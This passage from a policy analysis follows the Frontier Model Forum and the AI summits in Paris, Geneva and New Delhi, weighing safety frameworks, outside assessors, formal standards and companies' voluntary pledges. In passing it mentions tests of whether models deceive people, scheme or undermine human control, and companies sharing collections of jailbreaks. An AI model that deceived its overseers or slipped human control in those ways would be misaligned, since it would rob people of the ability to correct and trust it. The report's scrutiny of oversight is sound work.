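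Many people who had welcomed Bletchley were dismayed. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Touzet, the SaferAI panellist at the Forum's event, complained that the organisers had sidelined the international scientific report on AI safety. They pointed out that the summit programme had no follow-up on the frameworks companies had promised in Seoul, but they did see progress on risk management at the side events.

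The summit's declaration does not mention safety frameworks, which is strange because the summit was the deadline for publishing them. It only "notes" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

Others thought the change of subject was overdue. Before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described France's emphasis on openness and innovation as an appealing alternative to the American and British focus on security, but one that needed more work. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats but called the summit a missed opportunity. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, credited the summit with putting the sustainability of AI on the international agenda.

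Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* defends the change on the grounds that concern about existential risk had distracted people from the real dangers of advanced models. But its examples of these dangers include new kinds of cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, which are the Forum's main subjects. By this reasoning, the Paris summit should have spent more time on the Forum's work. The declaration's short paragraph on trust and safety instead promises to address risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

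### What the companies asked for

In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus more on AI's risks and the economic upheaval it could bring, but also on the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI.

OpenAI (2025) adapted more readily to the hosts' agenda. Its statement of 7 February covered economic growth, French customers and the summit's business day at the Station F startup campus before giving an update on its safety promises. OpenAI listed five reports on the safety of new systems since Seoul and tests of two models by the British and American safety institutes, and said it would revise its framework later that year. The account was substantive, but it wrongly called OpenAI a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, which was an agreement between governments.

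CSIS found that many of the Seoul signatories had complied with their commitments but that none presented its framework at the summit. Instead, they talked about innovation and promoted new products. The companies were only partly to blame, because France had left the frameworks off the programme, but their chief executives could still have raised the subject when they spoke. The companies seem mostly to have followed the hosts' agenda, with Anthropic a partial exception, and left discussion of the frameworks to their policy staff at events like the Forum's.

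### The technical reports and Geneva

After the Paris summit, the Forum published technical reports on capability assessments (April 2025), risk categories and thresholds (June), safeguards (June), and third-party assessments (August). It aimed to make companies' practices similar enough to compare. The Forum later said it had played "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks. That overstates its role, because the idea came from METR. The Forum's contribution was to work out the details and get six competitors to agree on some of them.

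Agreement on what safety frameworks should cover widened. In November 2024 the Frontier Model Forum saw no broad consensus on whether they should cover risks from increasingly autonomous systems. By April 2025 it listed autonomous AI research and development among the usual subjects of capability assessments. Some developers also tested whether models could deceive people or undermine human control.

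Meserole explained the reasoning behind safety frameworks on 10 July 2025 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, on a panel moderated by an Amazon executive. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), he argued that companies could manage many AI risks by adapting existing methods. But some risks might appear so quickly, and on such a scale, that "the harms don't materialize until it's too late to do anything about them". Meserole thought there was growing agreement that biological risks, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous research were of this kind. He argued that these risks needed a new instrument to identify the danger in advance.

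This is a good argument for frameworks. Industries usually improve their safety rules by studying accidents, which doesn't help if the first accident is a catastrophe. But without a record of accidents, nobody can check whether a company has set its threshold correctly, so it matters more who chooses it.

Two other panellists raised that problem. Brian Tse, who works on AI safety, called for binding rules for the most powerful systems and an international effort to define unacceptable outcomes. Tse said that what counts as safe "should not be left to the AI industry alone" and compared the danger to the unchecked risk-taking behind past financial crises. Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal said that self-regulation had not worked for social media and that companies' reports on their models had become less informative as the hype grew.

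Meserole's answer was greater openness and faster standard-setting. He wanted every developer of frontier models to publish a framework and regular updates on its implementation, so that the public could judge how far to trust the developer's products. He also hoped for formal standards as rigorous as the international standard for managing AI risk, but developed much faster than the four or five years he said that one had taken. This partly addresses Tiwari's complaint about disclosure, but not Tse's objection, because a company can be completely open about a threshold and still set it too laxly.

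### Outside assessors

The report on third-party assessments, published on 4 August, was the Forum's most direct treatment of who should check the companies' work. It describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's findings by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They can test the model with their own methods, as METR does for autonomous capabilities and Apollo Research does for scheming, or try to break through its safeguards. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity.

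The Forum took the practical problems seriously. Few organisations can do this work, and few people combine knowledge of AI with expertise in weapons or cyberattacks. Repeating a test exactly may require confidential information, and models can respond differently to small changes in wording. Outsiders can still help, for example by noticing that a biology test measures general knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, or that a company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

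But the report lets developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors may look, and has developers give them "only the minimum information necessary". It recommends outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" but never makes it a condition for releasing a model. It also allows a company's own staff to take part in some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests, although a review by staff is not a third-party assessment.

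*Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for rigorous outside audits, takes nearly the opposite position on access. It argues that frontier AI receives less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance, and calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to monitor companies continuously. The Forum's concern about leaks is legitimate, since thieves could also target an auditor with access to a model's weights or dangerous test results. That risk justifies strict security requirements for auditors, but not letting the company being audited decide how much auditors need to see.

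## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and what followed

India hosted the fourth summit, the India AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. On the last day, Meserole spoke at two sessions about outside checks on AI systems and formal standards for managing their risks. The pledges AI companies had made on the main stage the day before do not require outside checks or formal standards.

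About 600,000 people attended the summit in person, and 92 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, according to India's electronics and IT ministry (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The endorsers included China and the US, although the US had refused to sign the declaration in Paris.

### The two pledges

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (the New Delhi commitments) on 19 February. There are two commitments, both voluntary. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw counted four when reading them out because he split the second into parts.

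Under the first pledge, companies will publish statistics from anonymised records of how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and the economy. They can do so directly or through international collaborations, according to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026). *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the week by the consultancy The Asia Group, says the figures are due by the next summit and companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process. Neither account mentions a minimum level of detail, so a company could publish anything from a detailed dataset by country and occupation to one page of percentages.

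The second pledge is to evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings. Companies will work together on tools and benchmarks for languages that existing tests cover poorly. India, which has 22 official languages, needs such tests. At one of Meserole's sessions, a computer science student described thinking in two or three languages at once and asked how to keep a small model from going "haywire". OpenAI's standards lead, Esther Tetruashvily, replied that the company already tests its models in various languages, including Indian dialects, but the field needs more participants.

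It is less clear whether this pledge covers safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety testing to more languages, but the minister spoke only of making sure that AI "works effectively across languages and across countries". Testing for effectiveness might check whether a model gives good farming advice in Tamil, while testing for safety might check whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English also refuses in Tamil. Under the minister's wording, a company could keep the pledge by testing only for effectiveness.

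The Asia Group names 11 participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The ministry counted 13, but the other two are hard to identify, partly because the minister called the companies' leaders to the stage by first name. All six of the Forum's member firms took part, each in its own name.

### A lighter demand than Seoul's

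In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not stay below them. In New Delhi, companies committed to publishing information and building tests, but not to delaying a release under any circumstances. A company could keep both New Delhi commitments while releasing a model that had crossed every threshold in its own safety framework. This would break its Seoul promise, which the New Delhi commitments did not replace, but nothing agreed in New Delhi would make the breach easier to detect.

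One practical advantage of the new pledges is that anyone will be able to see whether a company has published usage figures by the next summit, whereas outsiders still struggle to tell whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. Governments also need the data, since the companies hold most of the evidence about what people do with their models. But the promise is easy for companies to keep, and figures showing wide adoption are good advertising.

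The idea of sharing usage data predates the New Delhi summit. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, said her organisation had called for it in a 2025 progress report and had already seen some companies move in that direction. Her remarks are in the transcript of Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026).

The minister credited the companies and India's own innovators, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the Forum helped draft the commitments. The Forum is also less likely to have had a large role than at Seoul, because the subject was labour-market statistics, which have little to do with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

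### Meserole on assurance

The Forum first appeared in New Delhi on 19 February, at a panel on secure deployment hosted by AI Safety Connect, which organises AI safety meetings around the summits, and DGA Group, an advisory firm. Meserole's remarks the next day are better documented.

The Partnership on AI's session that afternoon was about assurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. The speakers included Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, the African-language researcher Vukosi Marivate, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a member of the Forum's board.

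Meserole closed the session by picking out three themes. The first was that assurance has to mature, from evaluations through to safeguards, as agents spread and begin to interact. The second was that it has to be a global effort, with more cooperation between richer and poorer countries and standards that work across borders. The third was shared responsibility. Meserole praised Marivate's point that assurance should be built from the bottom up, and said everyone had a role "regardless of which sector you are in". He ended by urging the audience to download the Partnership on AI's two new reports and get involved.

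Meserole was summarising other people's arguments, so the remarks are weak evidence of what the Forum itself wants. They also leave out the difficult part of shared responsibility, which is who decides when a developer and an outside assessor disagree. The Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments had left most such decisions to the developer, and Meserole did not suggest changing that.

### From best practice to formal standard

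Two hours later Meserole joined a panel called "Setting the Rules: Global AI Standards for Growth and Governance". Three of the other seven panellists, Amanda Craig of Microsoft, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Tetruashvily, had also spoken at the Forum's event in Paris. The panel also included an official from Singapore's government and another from the Bureau of Indian Standards, while the known line-up in Paris had no such officials.

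Meserole argued, in the transcript of Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), that developers had converged on a set of best practices for frontier AI and that these now needed to "graduate into actual formal standards". He gave two main reasons. Managing severe risks costs money, so a company that does it alone may fall behind, whereas a common standard would put all companies on the same footing. Standards bodies are also open by definition, which gives their work a legitimacy that rules written by industry or government alone often lack.

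Meserole then distinguished between two kinds of standard. Under a process standard, a company has to identify a risk, evaluate it and put safeguards in place. Such a standard can last for years because these steps stay the same as models improve. Benchmarks provide the particular tests, which have to change as models become more capable. Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, said they have three parts: a taxonomy, a dataset and a system for evaluating the answers. The result is an estimate of how likely a model is to behave in a risky way under stated conditions.

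Neither kind of standard determines how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model gives a dangerous drug dose in two of every 1,000 answers. A company that uses the model to sort invoices may not care, while a hospital should. Weiss said that the people deploying a system would have to make this judgement, and that different sectors would set different thresholds. That works when the deployer and its customers bear most of the risk, but not when a model could help someone start an epidemic, because the people at risk are not customers and have no say in the decision.

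Meserole also said that standards matter to lawmakers because some US states require developers to have a safety framework but "don't specify what should actually be in the framework", and leave part of that to the standards process. This is slightly too strong for California's SB 53, which lists some required contents but leaves the thresholds to each company. Barnhart similarly said that regulation already refers to standards nobody has written yet.

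This gives the Forum a way to influence regulation without lobbying. Its members' staff help write guidance on best practice, the guidance feeds into a formal standard, and regulators then treat meeting the standard as evidence that a company has complied with the law. This isn't improper, and people who build frontier models know things that standards bodies need to know. But it is then very important that those bodies are open in practice as well as on paper. Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm pointed out that many smaller companies lack the resources to take part.

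An audience member asked how the public would know that work driven by industry would not produce something that "cheaply satisfies the industry", and how governments could audit such a programme when they lacked the technical skills. Barnhart answered the first question by saying that regulators would not accept a weak or abstract standard as proof of compliance, so the law itself creates a minimum. That is a reasonable answer if regulators can tell a weak standard from a strong one, but the questioner doubted that they could. Nobody answered the second question. The moderator had asked for soundbites, and Meserole did not speak again.

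The slow pace of standard-setting is another problem. Lee Wan Sie, the Singaporean official, hoped that the International Organization for Standardization would accept methods for benchmarking and red teaming within a year, but admitted that in her experience "it takes a while". If the first standard took the four or five years that Meserole had complained of in Geneva, developers would replace their models several times before it appeared.

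### How observers judged the summit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, said of the companies' pledges, "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," and hoped that binding international agreements would follow, as Nolan reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute criticized the official outcome for leaving out risks, from child safety to loss of control, that people had discussed "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that the pledges avoid the question of how companies make safety decisions before deploying a model.

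Hodes's complaint is the most precise of these, and it is correct, because neither pledge would change a company's decision to release a model.

DGA Group also concluded that safety was not a core theme. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all in the leaders' public discussions. During the negotiations, a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of open tools and benchmarks that had not yet launched when the summit ended. DGA Group saw no other concrete progress on standards or evaluations. Its account is more convincing because it advises companies on policy and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the neglect of safety.

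There is a good case for the change of subject. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* explains that much of the world wants to share in AI and fears being shut out by cost, regulation or poorly suited systems. Exclusion is an urgent problem for a country whose languages the leading models handle poorly. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from Carnegie India, describe a move from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, which suggests that safety took on a broader meaning rather than disappearing.

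The broader meaning also failed to satisfy people concerned about present harms. Amnesty International said that the summit had failed to secure concrete commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems, and that voluntary pledges and industry standards could not replace enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Campaigners had made much the same complaint about Bletchley, which had concentrated on the opposite set of risks. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found that the declaration contained principles but no accountability mechanisms, and argued that the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI should supply them.

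The New Delhi summit shifted the subject from future dangers to present benefits, but governments still had no way to make companies keep their promises, which had been the main weakness of the earlier summits. The US opposed creating an enforcement mechanism. In his speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and offered other countries American technology.

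### The Forum's work after New Delhi

The Forum kept to its usual subjects. It published a technical report on managing cyber risks three days before the summit opened. Three days after the summit closed, it published a brief on adversarial distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. None of the publications it lists for 2026 mentions the summit in its title.

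On the summit's opening day, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year of its information-sharing agreement. Member companies had exchanged information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. They had also shared collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how much the companies shared or whether the sharing prevented any harm. Still, competitors rarely tell each other about their weaknesses, and the agreement probably does more for safety than either of the New Delhi commitments.

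The Forum planned to extend the scheme to frontier developers outside its membership and to build channels to governments. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on export control law. The answer could determine whether the scheme becomes international, because some of the developers outside the Forum, such as Mistral and Cohere, are foreign.

On 7 July the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on multilingual evaluations, the subject of the second New Delhi pledge. The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyber risks. These belong to the safety side of the problem, which the minister's wording had left out. The pledge may have prompted the work, but the Forum had its own reasons to do it, because attackers can make requests in any language and safeguards tested mainly in English may fail in others. The brief is the closest thing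 to a link between the Forum's technical work and what its members promised in India.

### More pledges, and Geneva

Companies made more promises in the autumn. Six signed the White House's joint commitment in September, which Duball took as a sign that the US would stick to self-regulation. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

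The Forum's members split over the two documents. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. It is unclear whether the Forum took a position on the Paris Call. The promise of shared alerts is close to the Forum's work, so it would have had something to contribute, but endorsing a text that two of its funders had declined to sign would have been awkward.

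Google did sign the next set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, in early December, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others. These ten principles for "human-centred" AI grew out of a meeting called by King Charles III. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that they were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations. Companies that want a neutral body to write their common promises evidently have choices other than the Forum.

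Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the Partnership on AI committed to holding regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to help organisations prepare. It wants to use the calls to align outside expertise with the summit's aims and to put its report on assurance into practice.

The companies' usage figures are also due by the Geneva summit, as their safety frameworks were by the Paris summit. France left the frameworks off its programme, but the Swiss organisers could give the companies a session to present their figures and take questions.
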